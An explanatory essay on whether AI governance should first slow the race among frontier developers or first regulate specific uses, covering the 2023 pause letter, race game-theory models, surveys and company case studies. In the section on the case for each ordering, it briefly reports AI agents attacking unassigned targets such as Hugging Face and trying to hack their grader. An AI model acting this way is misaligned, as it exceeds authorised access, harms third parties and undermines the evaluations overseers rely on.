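# Should AI governance first restrain competition between developers or regulate particular uses?

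## The two orderings and what "first" means

AI governance covers the laws, standards, treaties and company policies that direct how developers build artificial intelligence and how people use it. People who work on it disagree about where to begin. One camp would first limit the race among the companies that build the most capable systems. Another would first regulate particular uses and products, such as hiring software or chatbots, whose harms are already visible. The disagreement became widely known in March 2023 through an open letter and a reply to it.

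### The letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it. The institute (FLI), a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. FLI's reason was an "out-of-control race" towards systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general, and it wanted ordinary regulation "in parallel",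 including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks, audits and liability for harm.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models, had appeared in FLI's footnotes. On 31 March its authors replied to FLI through the Distributed AI Research Institute. They argued that the harms that mattered were those companies were already causing: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands (DAIR, 2023). They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and hold builders accountable for what their products put out. They agreed with FLI about watermarking but rejected the talk of "powerful digital minds", which they thought drew attention away from the people whom AI systems were hurting. They also rejected the picture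 of the race as "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

No general halt came. Six months later, Axios's *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described the work as "still charging ahead". OpenAI, however, may have done roughly what FLI had asked. Marcus, in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months. Altman gave no reason, and Marcus, who had signed the letter, guessed at a technical one. By the time the letter's six months were up, FLI had moved on to asking, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), for registration of large computing resources, audits, and licences that a developer would get only after proving a system safe.

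The question returned in 2026, this time from inside the industry. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called for slower capability gains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the idea of pausing had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

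### What each side would regulate

Restraint first is the view that AI governance should limit competitive pressure among developers before it regulates particular uses. This pressure, often called race dynamics, pushes each developer to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

The instruments of restraint differ a good deal in how much they stop:

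- A pause halts a class of training for a set time, as FLI proposed.
- A compute cap puts a ceiling on the computing power that may go into a training run. FLI suggested in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that a pause could itself work this way, since computation is a fair proxy for how powerful a model will be.
- A waiting period lets a developer finish a new frontier model but bars it, for a fixed time, from using that model to build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days as an experiment.
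- An agreed slowdown, or pacing, keeps training going at a deliberately lower speed so that safety work can keep up.
- A treaty extends limits across borders. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want states to build an "Off Switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work on demand (controls on specialised chips, for instance), and later to use it for an international halt.

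People who favour restraint disagree about whether to stop or slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks slowing is nowhere near enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car.

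"Uses first" is the view that rules on particular uses and designs should come before any limit on the pace of development. Many such rules already exist. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Some rules ban particular uses. Nearly all states prohibit sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented, and some cities forbid their own agencies to use facial recognition. Other rules impose duties on high-risk uses. In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a law requiring developers of systems that make consequential decisions to take reasonable care against discrimination, then postponed it until at least June 2026. Design rules, or product standards, govern how companies build their systems. California, for example, requires developers of generative AI to enable watermarks and records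 of where content came from. Liability applies after the fact, as when Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photographs for its facial recognition service, settled a privacy suit for $50 million.

Some regulation fits neither description. Developer-based regulation applies to large AI companies, whatever the model or use. For example, a law might require a company to give outside evaluators standing access to its staff and training processes, without limiting the speed of development or mentioning hiring or credit. In practice, the categories overlap. The licences that FLI wanted in September 2023 governed the release of a product, but a developer that has to prove safety before release will probably release later, and so will its competitors.

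### Three meanings of "first"

Saying that one kind of rule should come first can mean that legislators should pass it earlier. It can also mean that the rule has a stronger claim to political attention, which is scarce because a legislature has limited hearing days and expert staff. Or it can mean that the other kind of rule will fail without it.

A measure can come first in time without being more important than the others, as FLI's position in March 2023 shows. FLI wanted the pause immediately and said its other measures would take longer than six months. But it denied that the pause deserved more attention than present harms. Asked whether it cared about discrimination or misinformation, FLI replied that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges" and pointed to its support for the EU AI Act and for action by US regulators on misleading claims about AI.

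Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, still saw the letter as a bid for attention. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said that it "asserts a set of priorities" that benefits FLI's supporters. The 2023 quarrel was therefore partly about different claims, but only partly, because a campaign can absorb attention whatever its organisers intend. Later events give some evidence that the letter did not simply crowd out other concerns. Axios reported that in the six months after the letter, the White House drew safety commitments from technology companies, and regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their AI rules. How much of that the letter caused is unclear, since ChatGPT was already making AI a political subject. Marcus also complained in FLI's September statement that no new laws had passed.

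The case for restraint first depends mostly on the precondition claim. If use rules hold up well while developers race, a government can pursue both, and the only question left about order is scheduling. The claim is also the easiest of the three to check, by seeing whether use rules collapse under competitive pressure. Restraint can in turn depend on regulation. Amodei describes embedded evaluators, a duty on developers, as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. If so, some regulation of companies has to exist before restraint can work, and "restraint first" is wrong about timing even if restraint matters most.

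### The case for each ordering

Those who put restraint first reason from the developer's position. A company that spends three extra months on testing may lose its lead to a rival that does not, so it tests less than it would if it had no competitors. FLI believed in 2023 that the laboratories themselves would have liked a pause but that competition kept them from taking one. A rule on hiring software does not reduce this pressure. It also takes effect only once somebody puts a model to use, whereas some dangers arise during training and testing. Amodei's chief example is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, among them the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. No customer was using those agents. A rule on credit scoring would not cover such a case, though laws against computer intrusion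 might apply afterwards. Amodei has an interest here, as his company competes with OpenAI and had gone public less than two weeks before his November essay, but this does not undermine the point about timing.

There is also some evidence that safety promises erode during a race. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a panel of outside reviewers grading AI companies for FLI described changes to the companies' safety frameworks as "moving the goalposts". This does not show that a race would also weaken laws, because the companies had made those pledges voluntarily and could rewrite them at will, which a firm cannot do with a statute on hiring. Weakening laws would take a further step, such as lobbying or a government that fears falling behind a rival country.

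Those who put uses first answer that regulators can act now on harms they can already describe. When hiring software rejects an applicant, regulators can identify both the applicant and the firm that sold the software, and courts can start from anti-discrimination and privacy law. Curl and Rozenshtein, who take no side on particular policies, conclude that an intervention tends to work better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. They add that measures closer to the chips and models are blunter. DAIR would go further and say that the race itself results from corporate choices made for profit, which regulation can change. If developers had to pay for the damage their systems do, rushing would become more expensive for all of them. On this view, liability and rules on particular uses are a way to restrain the race, so regulators need not wait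 for it to slow before adopting them.

A visible harm can still be hard to legislate against. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds. Researchers have studied bias in automated decisions for nearly a decade and have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which no system can satisfy at the same time. If lawmakers regulate uses first, they have the advantage of knowing whom the harm falls on, but they may not know what rule would prevent it.

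### The objection about delayed benefits

The most common objection to restraint is that it makes people wait for things they need. A delay cost is the benefit lost because a technology, or some use of it, arrives later. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published some months before the FLI letter, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) argued for taking slowdowns seriously. She wrote that a later arrival may be fine for posterity, but that people now alive could die just short of a cure, and she listed this among the motives that made her colleagues reluctant to discuss the subject. Advocates of restraint acknowledge this loss. Barnett and Scher, who think the present course may well end in human extinction, list slower benefits as a drawback of the halt they favour. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later.

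It is less clear how much this favours regulating uses first, because use rules also cause delays. Grace's own example is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. That ban restricted one kind of product, not biology as a whole. Curl and Rozenshtein make a similar point about bias rules, which can send decisions back to people who are slower and have biases of their own. A cap on frontier training reaches further than a rule on hiring software, because it delays everything, known or unknown, that would have depended on the next model. Such a cap need not affect systems already on the market, though, and FLI's pause would not have.

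### The regulator's timing problem

Both camps face what David Collingridge called the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980 (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody can foresee its social consequences then. By the time the bad ones show up, the technology is often so much a part of the economy that controlling it is very hard. A law-review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, gives the usual explanation that young technologies are still changing shape, and their effects become evident only as firms deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life.

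Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that a government that acts too early on AI may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules, while one that acts too late may find that it can no longer govern in any meaningful way. They think AI makes this problem worse because its capabilities advance within months, while regulatory institutions developed around slower technologies.

The dilemma affects each ordering differently. Use rules can draw on what deployed products have done, but by then employers have bought the software and companies have built businesses on it. Restraint comes earlier and keeps options open, but regulators know less when they impose it. Grace records the objection that regulators cannot govern advanced AI well because it does not yet exist and everyone is ignorant about it. Amodei raises a similar worry about 2023. He says that a pause is worth having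 only if there is something to learn during it, and that studying that year's models to understand later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Häggström's analogy of a driver in fog supports the opposite response, since not knowing where the edge is gives one a reason to stop. The disagreement is about whether people learn about the danger mainly by building more capable systems or by studying the ones they have, and about how bad the first serious mistake would be.

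Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate before they decide what to restrict, through reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, testing expertise and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Barnett and Scher, who expect far worse outcomes and want far stronger measures, also put building capacity before the halt they propose. Such preparation delays few benefits and leaves open whether restraint or use rules should follow. However, it mostly addresses the shortage of knowledge. Even if officials are well informed, companies and their customers may have invested too much to change course by the time the evidence comes in.

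## When a race makes developers cut safety: two models and the evidence

The case for restraining competition first depends on the assumption that a developer with close rivals takes less care than it would alone. Two models make this assumption precise using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In both, a developer gains speed by skipping precautions, but a race leads to carelessness only under certain conditions, which are narrower than people suggest in public debate.

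### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so taking precautions makes it less likely to win. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and then only that team's safety level matters. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

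Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to it, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, the teams are nearly level and a small cut in safety can decide the race. A team gains little by dropping its precautions when µ is high, because the teams' abilities usually lie far apart.

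Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with losing to a rival, is worth e times the safety level, so the team gains ε × e × (safety level) / µ.
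- It also runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n.

The gain and the cost balance when

safety level = µ / (e × n),

and if µ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the winner is as likely to cause a disaster as not. With five teams it falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take every precaution although they are still racing.

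The result depends on what the teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, weak teams take more risk than strong ones, because risk is their only way to win. If every team knows every capability, the level of risk depends on the leader's lead over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety below the leader's by more than that lead. The runner-up benefits from doing this until the leader's own safety has dropped to the lead divided by e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes very few precautions.

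The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always raises the danger. More teams usually do too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk is slightly lower with five teams than with two (4.0% against 4.7%), because the winner of a larger race is less likely to be a weak team that cut safety. The danger is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the parameters, but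 knowing everyone's can be safer when µ and enmity are both low.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rival groups could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. Teams that trusted one another might also agree to leave the equilibrium when it was especially dangerous, which is close to what advocates of pacing want. The result about knowledge is less helpful to those advocates, because a law that makes developers publish their progress could, on this model, make the leader less careful. But the harmful knowledge here is about capability. The model leaves out proof that a rival is keeping up its precautions, which might calm a race.

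The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that the race has one finish line, developers choose only once, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and no government can punish anyone.

### The model of Han and colleagues

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked more directly when a regulator should step in. In their model, two teams race through a series of development rounds. A safe team pays for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them, pays nothing, and moves at a speed s greater than 1. If s is 1.5, for example, the unsafe team is 50% faster. Each round brings some income from products on the market, and the first team to complete the last round wins a large prize, which the teams share if they tie.

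The unsafe team risks a setback in which it loses everything it has earned. The probability of this is p if the team is unsafe in every round, and half that if it is unsafe in half of them. Somebody may also detect the unsafe work in any round, and the team then loses that round's income. Han and colleagues compared three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying what the rival did in the previous round. They used evolutionary game theory to find out which behaviour spreads as a population of simulated teams gradually copies the strategies that earn most.

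In a short race the prize dwarfs the income from products, so income, costs and detection drop out of the sums. Let the prize be worth 1 per round to a safe team that wins it alone. An unsafe team gets there s times sooner, which makes the prize worth s per round, but it keeps the prize only with probability 1 − p. A team's payoffs are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
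| **Unsafe** | (1 − p) × s | (1 − p) × s/2 |

Both teams do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p) × s/2, that is, when

p > 1 − 1/s.

What a single team will do is a separate matter. Han and colleagues used a test called risk dominance, which amounts to asking what a team should do if it thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Such a team adds up each row of the table. The safe row comes to 1/2 and the unsafe row to (1 − p) × 3s/2, so safety is the better bet only when

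p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Between the two bounds lies what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone:

1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s).

In this zone, everyone would gain if all teams were safe, yet unsafe behaviour spreads. For s = 1.5, the zone runs from a p of about 0.33 to about 0.78. At p = 0.6, for example, two safe teams get 0.5 each. A team that switches to unsafe work while its rival stays safe gets 0.6, so each has a reason to switch. If both switch, they get 0.3 each.

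Conditional safety does not help in a short race, because a team that starts safe and then matches its unsafe rival's speed is already behind and never catches up.

### Why the model favours restraint only under conditions

Outside the dilemma zone, enforcing safety either has no effect or does harm. At p = 0.9, a team facing a safe rival would get only 0.15 by being unsafe and 0.5 by staying safe, so teams choose safety without a rule. At p = 0.2, two unsafe teams get 0.6 each. Forcing both to be safe would cut this to 0.5, because it would delay the prize to remove a small risk. This is a simple case of the loss from delay described in the previous section.

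More competitors strengthen the case for intervening. With five teams, the lower bound stays at 0.33 but the upper bound rises to 0.94, because an unsafe team is more likely to win when there are more teams. As the number of teams grows, the region in which fear of a setback is enough to keep developers careful shrinks towards zero.

The model also assumes that only the racers can be hurt, which makes intervention look less useful than it might be. In a variant, Han and colleagues let an unsafe team's setback damage its safe rival too, and in a short race the bounds did not move. But neither version counts harm to the public, which is the harm most people worry about. Counting it would lower the bound above which safety is better for everyone, without changing each developer's private incentives. If each setback caused outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, then with two teams and s =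 1.5, the bottom of the dilemma zone would fall from 0.33 to under 0.02. A critic of regulation who points to the large region where racing is harmless has to assume that a developer's failures mostly hurt the developer itself.

The length of the race matters even more. In one set of simulations, the prize was 10,000 and products earned 4 per round. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than product income. Over a million rounds, it is worth only 0.01 per round, so teams care about steady income instead. In the longer race, speed has no effect on the bounds, and the chance of detection becomes decisive. Careful teams generally do well, and conditional safety now works because a team has plenty of time to respond to a rival that cuts corners.

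In these long races, the dilemma can reverse. With a safety cost of 1 per round and no detection, teams would earn more if all of them were unsafe, unless p exceeds 0.5. But conditionally safe teams can compete with unsafe ones once p reaches 0.25. Between those values, teams tend to be more careful than would maximise their earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking. The same caveat about outsiders applies, perhaps more strongly.

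In an article for The Conversation, members of the team called the short races "sprints" and the long ones "marathons", and advised governments to regulate the sprints first. They warned that one rule for all AI races would produce some bad outcomes. Their advice matches neither ordering in this debate, because they set priorities by how soon a race will end, not by whether a rule covers a model or a use.

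The model's treatment of detection still bears on whether to restrain competition or regulate uses first. A team caught working unsafely loses its product income for that round, much as it would under a rule that takes an unsafe product off the market. In a short race, this penalty has no effect on either bound, because the teams are racing for the final prize rather than product income. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which the team keeps losing income in later rounds, and the short-race result did not change. In a long race, the same penalties work well. The short-race result is the best formal support for the claim that use rules will not hold while a race is on, but it covers only penalties that don't affect the final prize. A law that could take the prize away, by barring an unsafe developer from selling its most advanced model, would change the teams' incentives.

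To act on the model, a regulator would need to know how long the race will last, how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions and how likely a setback is. *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, a later summary by Han, Santos and colleagues of their work, acknowledges that data on the last two are usually missing early on, when they would be most useful. When they simulated a regulator that punished every risk-taker, it stifled beneficial innovation wherever the gain from speed outweighed the risk. They instead propose a voluntary agreement in which companies choose whether to promise to act safely, and the regulator punishes only those that break that promise. This needs less information than a general ban and resembles an agreed slowdown with penalties for cheating. But companies can stay out, and a developer convinced it is about to win might not sign.

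*To Regulate or Not*, the journal version, cites in its abstract the Thomas theorem, a sociological principle that a situation people believe to be real has real consequences. Companies that believe they are in a short race will act accordingly, even if the prize is decades away. If so, talk of a race is part of the problem, much as DAIR argued in 2023.

### Testing the premise on people

Both models assume that people respond to rivals in a calculating way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this assumption on 338 people recruited online. Han had also led the work on the earlier model. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and in each round chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race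 lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but could lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than people facing 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict how they played. When the researchers then searched the data for other patterns, the best-supported one was imitation. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

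The effect that gave the article its title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the one in front was less likely to switch to unsafe play, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect seems to disappear for players who had just played unsafe themselves.

The experiment is therefore better evidence of how unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors than of whether competition causes it. Every participant had a rival, and the unsafe option paid more in every round, so somebody playing alone might have chosen it too. Without a group of solo players, we can't tell. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the competitive structure never varied and that their main findings were exploratory. They also note that each round's choice depends on everything before it, so even the pattern of imitation is a correlation.

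### What experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of opinion. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

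Assuming nothing changes, experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. But they gave it a lower chance of a catastrophic outcome, 16.6%, compared with about 21% for each of the other two and 18% for the concentration of power. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, it was not among the five most common answers.

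The figures for pragmatic measures are more relevant to which approach should come first. With these measures, experts put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 7%, one of the largest reductions in the study, while five other risks stay above 10%. They seem to think that a race is dangerous but could be controlled without extraordinary effort. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these measures brief, so one expert may have had an agreed slowdown in mind and another stricter product liability. They also point out that severe risks have more room to fall.

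The study cannot test whether races make developers careless, because the definition of competitive dynamics that the experts read already included that idea. The definition described developers or states racing for advantage and thereby "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts estimated how bad this would be. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry more than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues mention research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records. The study is also not wholly independent of the models, since Han is among its many authors, most of whom were on the expert panel.

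For most of the risks, the experts thought that the developers of general-purpose systems, together with governments and regulators, had the main duty to act. They thought that users and the public were the most exposed and had little power to protect themselves. This is an argument for regulating developers, not only the people who use AI. A government can do this without slowing developers down.

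### What happened inside four companies

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, looked for the effects of competition inside companies. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company's ethics reviewers and safety committees have little influence on what it builds or when it releases it, even though the company may sincerely believe in them. He compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements, journalism and academic work.

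He points to Google's dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and its cuts to teams responsible for ethical oversight. He adds that Google had scattered this oversight across engineering, legal, policy and product departments, so nobody had the authority to settle a dispute. He also cites the departure of prominent safety researchers from OpenAI and the company's leadership crisis in 2023. In his account, Meta tended to react to problems after releasing a product, while Microsoft had the most developed review procedures and the least visible conflict. He concludes that reviewers at all four companies could advise but could rarely delay a release.

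This fits what the models predict, but it is weak evidence that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies partly because they had well-documented disputes over ethics, so he was bound to find some. All four faced strong competition, so the study can't compare them with a company that faced less competition. A monopolist might also overrule its ethics staff to save money. The Microsoft case raises a different doubt, because if companies with many disputes and companies with few both support the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. Frimpong worked alone from public sources, and he presents the study as a way to develop a theory, not as a measurement.

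He wants review bodies that can delay a release and minimum periods for testing, neither of which requires an industry-wide slowdown. A company that adopted these measures alone would lose time against its competitors. A law that imposed the same testing period on every developer would remove that disadvantage, at least among the developers it covered, and would also slow the race a little.

### A withdrawn pledge

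Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 is a more direct case. The policy ties model development to safeguards, and the company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

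This rule explicitly takes rivals' position into account, so linking it to competition does not require an outsider's interpretation. It also closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result for a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability, where a leader can likewise take precautions in proportion to its lead.

Even so, the change shows what one company was willing to promise, not how carefully it worked. A developer can drop a pledge and keep testing as thoroughly as before. Competition is also a convenient explanation for a company that wants fewer constraints for other reasons, such as revenue or investors' expectations. Anthropic later delayed training, so the withdrawal did not mean it would never slow down. The episode is good evidence that voluntary promises are weak in a race, but, like the retreat from pledges that Axios described, it is much weaker evidence about laws.

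### Can rivals compete on safety?

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can lower standards and calls this "very real", but he says it can also raise them in a "Race to the Top". In his account, when a company adopts a responsible practice and gains something its rivals want, such as talented staff, loyal customers or good press, the rivals copy the practice to keep up.

His main example is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that although the strategy works best for the company in the lead, a safety-minded company that takes the lead also speeds up the whole field.

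The mechanism is plausible. Skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work, and neither model gives a careful team any advantage in hiring or sales. But the evidence is the recollection of a chief executive whose company was founded on this theory, and he does not name the practices or the rivals. Practices that put little burden on a developer probably spread this way more easily than burdensome ones. A promise to stop work when safeguards fall short is about as burdensome as a practice can be, and Anthropic weakened its own promise.

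The model of Han and colleagues gives a rough idea of how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose careful companies attract such good staff that skipping precautions makes a rival only 10% faster instead of 50%. With s = 1.1, the dilemma zone for two teams in a short race runs from about 0.09 to 0.70. This zone is lower than the one at 50%, but wider, because the faster team still takes the whole prize however small its lead. To remove the dilemma, a reputation for safety would have to make careful developers at least as fast as careless ones, or winning would have to depend on something besides finishing first. Customers could bring about the second by refusing to buy from a careless winner, and so could a law that kept its products off the market.

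## A model of adoption sector by sector: Acemoglu and Lensman

The race models end once somebody has built the technology, so they leave out the later decisions of schools, banks and hospitals about whether to use it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast each sector should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be dangerous, and whether a government can achieve that pace with one rule for all sectors or needs a separate rule for each. They cite FLI's letter, and in their 2023 working paper of the same title they wrote that economists had done little to find out whether slowing such a technology would ever make sense.

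### The set-up

Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. Their examples are mass unemployment, cyberattacks carried out with AI, and disinformation that harms democracy. After a disaster, society would like to return to the old technology, but some sectors can't. For instance, schools that have come to rely on language models may be unable to drop them even when it is clear that students learn less.

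The model has these quantities:

- QO and QN are the qualities of the old and new technologies. They grow at yearly rates gO and gN, and gN is the larger.
- α measures how well the new technology suits a sector, which produces QO a year with the old technology and α × QN with the new one.
- δ measures how harmful a sector is. After a disaster, a sector that still uses the new technology does damage of δ × QN a year, so the damage grows as the technology improves.
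- η is the probability that a sector using the new technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back.
- μ is the probability, as society sees it, that a disaster is coming at all.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming. A λ of 0.1 means an average wait of ten years.
- ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less a benefit counts for arriving a year later.

Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one. By Bayes' rule, μ falls at the rate λ × μ × (1 − μ). With λ = 0.1, it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 after about eight years without a disaster. This happens even if nobody uses the technology, because the speed of learning in the model doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted it.

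### When a sector should switch

Imagine a planner who chooses for every sector and wants the most output, net of damage, over time. Before any disaster, the planner should switch a sector to the new technology if

α × QN − QO > μλη × [ QO / (ρ − gO) + (δ − α) × QN / (ρ − gN) ].

The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket adds up what a stuck sector loses. The sector permanently gives up the output of the old technology and keeps doing more damage than its own output is worth. The main version of the model assumes that δ is at least as large as α, so going back to the old technology after a disaster is always right. Dividing by ρ − g converts a growing yearly amount into a present value. If the discount rate is 4% and growth is 2%, a loss that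 starts at 1 a year counts as 1/0.02 = 50.

If α and η are the same everywhere, sectors differ only in how harmful they are, and the condition reduces to a damage threshold L. A sector should use the new technology if its δ is below L, where

(L − α) / (ρ − gN) = (α − QO/QN) / (μλη) − (QO/QN) / (ρ − gO).

The numerator α − QO/QN is this year's gain relative to the quality of the new technology. Dividing it by μλη gives the largest loss that would be worth risking for that gain. Subtracting the last term removes the part of the loss that comes from giving up the old technology. The result is the present value of the net damage that a sector can be allowed to risk. Multiplying it by ρ − gN converts it to a yearly amount.

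This example uses α = 1, ρ = 0.04, μ = 0.2, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The new technology is 1.5 times as good as the old, and growth is 0.01 with the old technology and 0.02 with the new. Then μλη is 0.01, and the right side of the formula is 0.333/0.01 − 0.667/0.03, or about 11.1. Multiplying by 0.02 gives 0.22, so L is about 1.22. The table shows what happens when one number changes. Its last column assumes that the sectors' damages are spread evenly between 1 and 5.

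| Case | L | Sectors that should adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.22 | 6% |
| New growth of 0.03 instead of 0.02 | 1.11 | 3% |
| μ of 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 1.89 | 22% |

Halving the believed probability of a disaster matters far more here than the change in growth. In practice, the threshold would rise further, to about 2.13, over the eight years this takes, because the new technology's lead over the old one would have grown.

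### Why faster growth calls for slower adoption

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. In the example, a sector with δ = 1.2 does net damage of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 a year once stuck. This counts as a loss of 15 if the technology improves by 2% a year, and 30 if it improves by 3%. The expected yearly loss from adopting then rises from 0.48 to 0.63, while the gain stays at 0.50, so at 3% the sector should wait instead of switching.

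A short delay also loses a smaller share of the technology's value when growth is fast, because more of that value lies in the distant future. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that as gN approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption at any given date falls to zero. Faster growth also favors earlier adoption, because the technology becomes worth having sooner, but this effect can dominate only in the early years.

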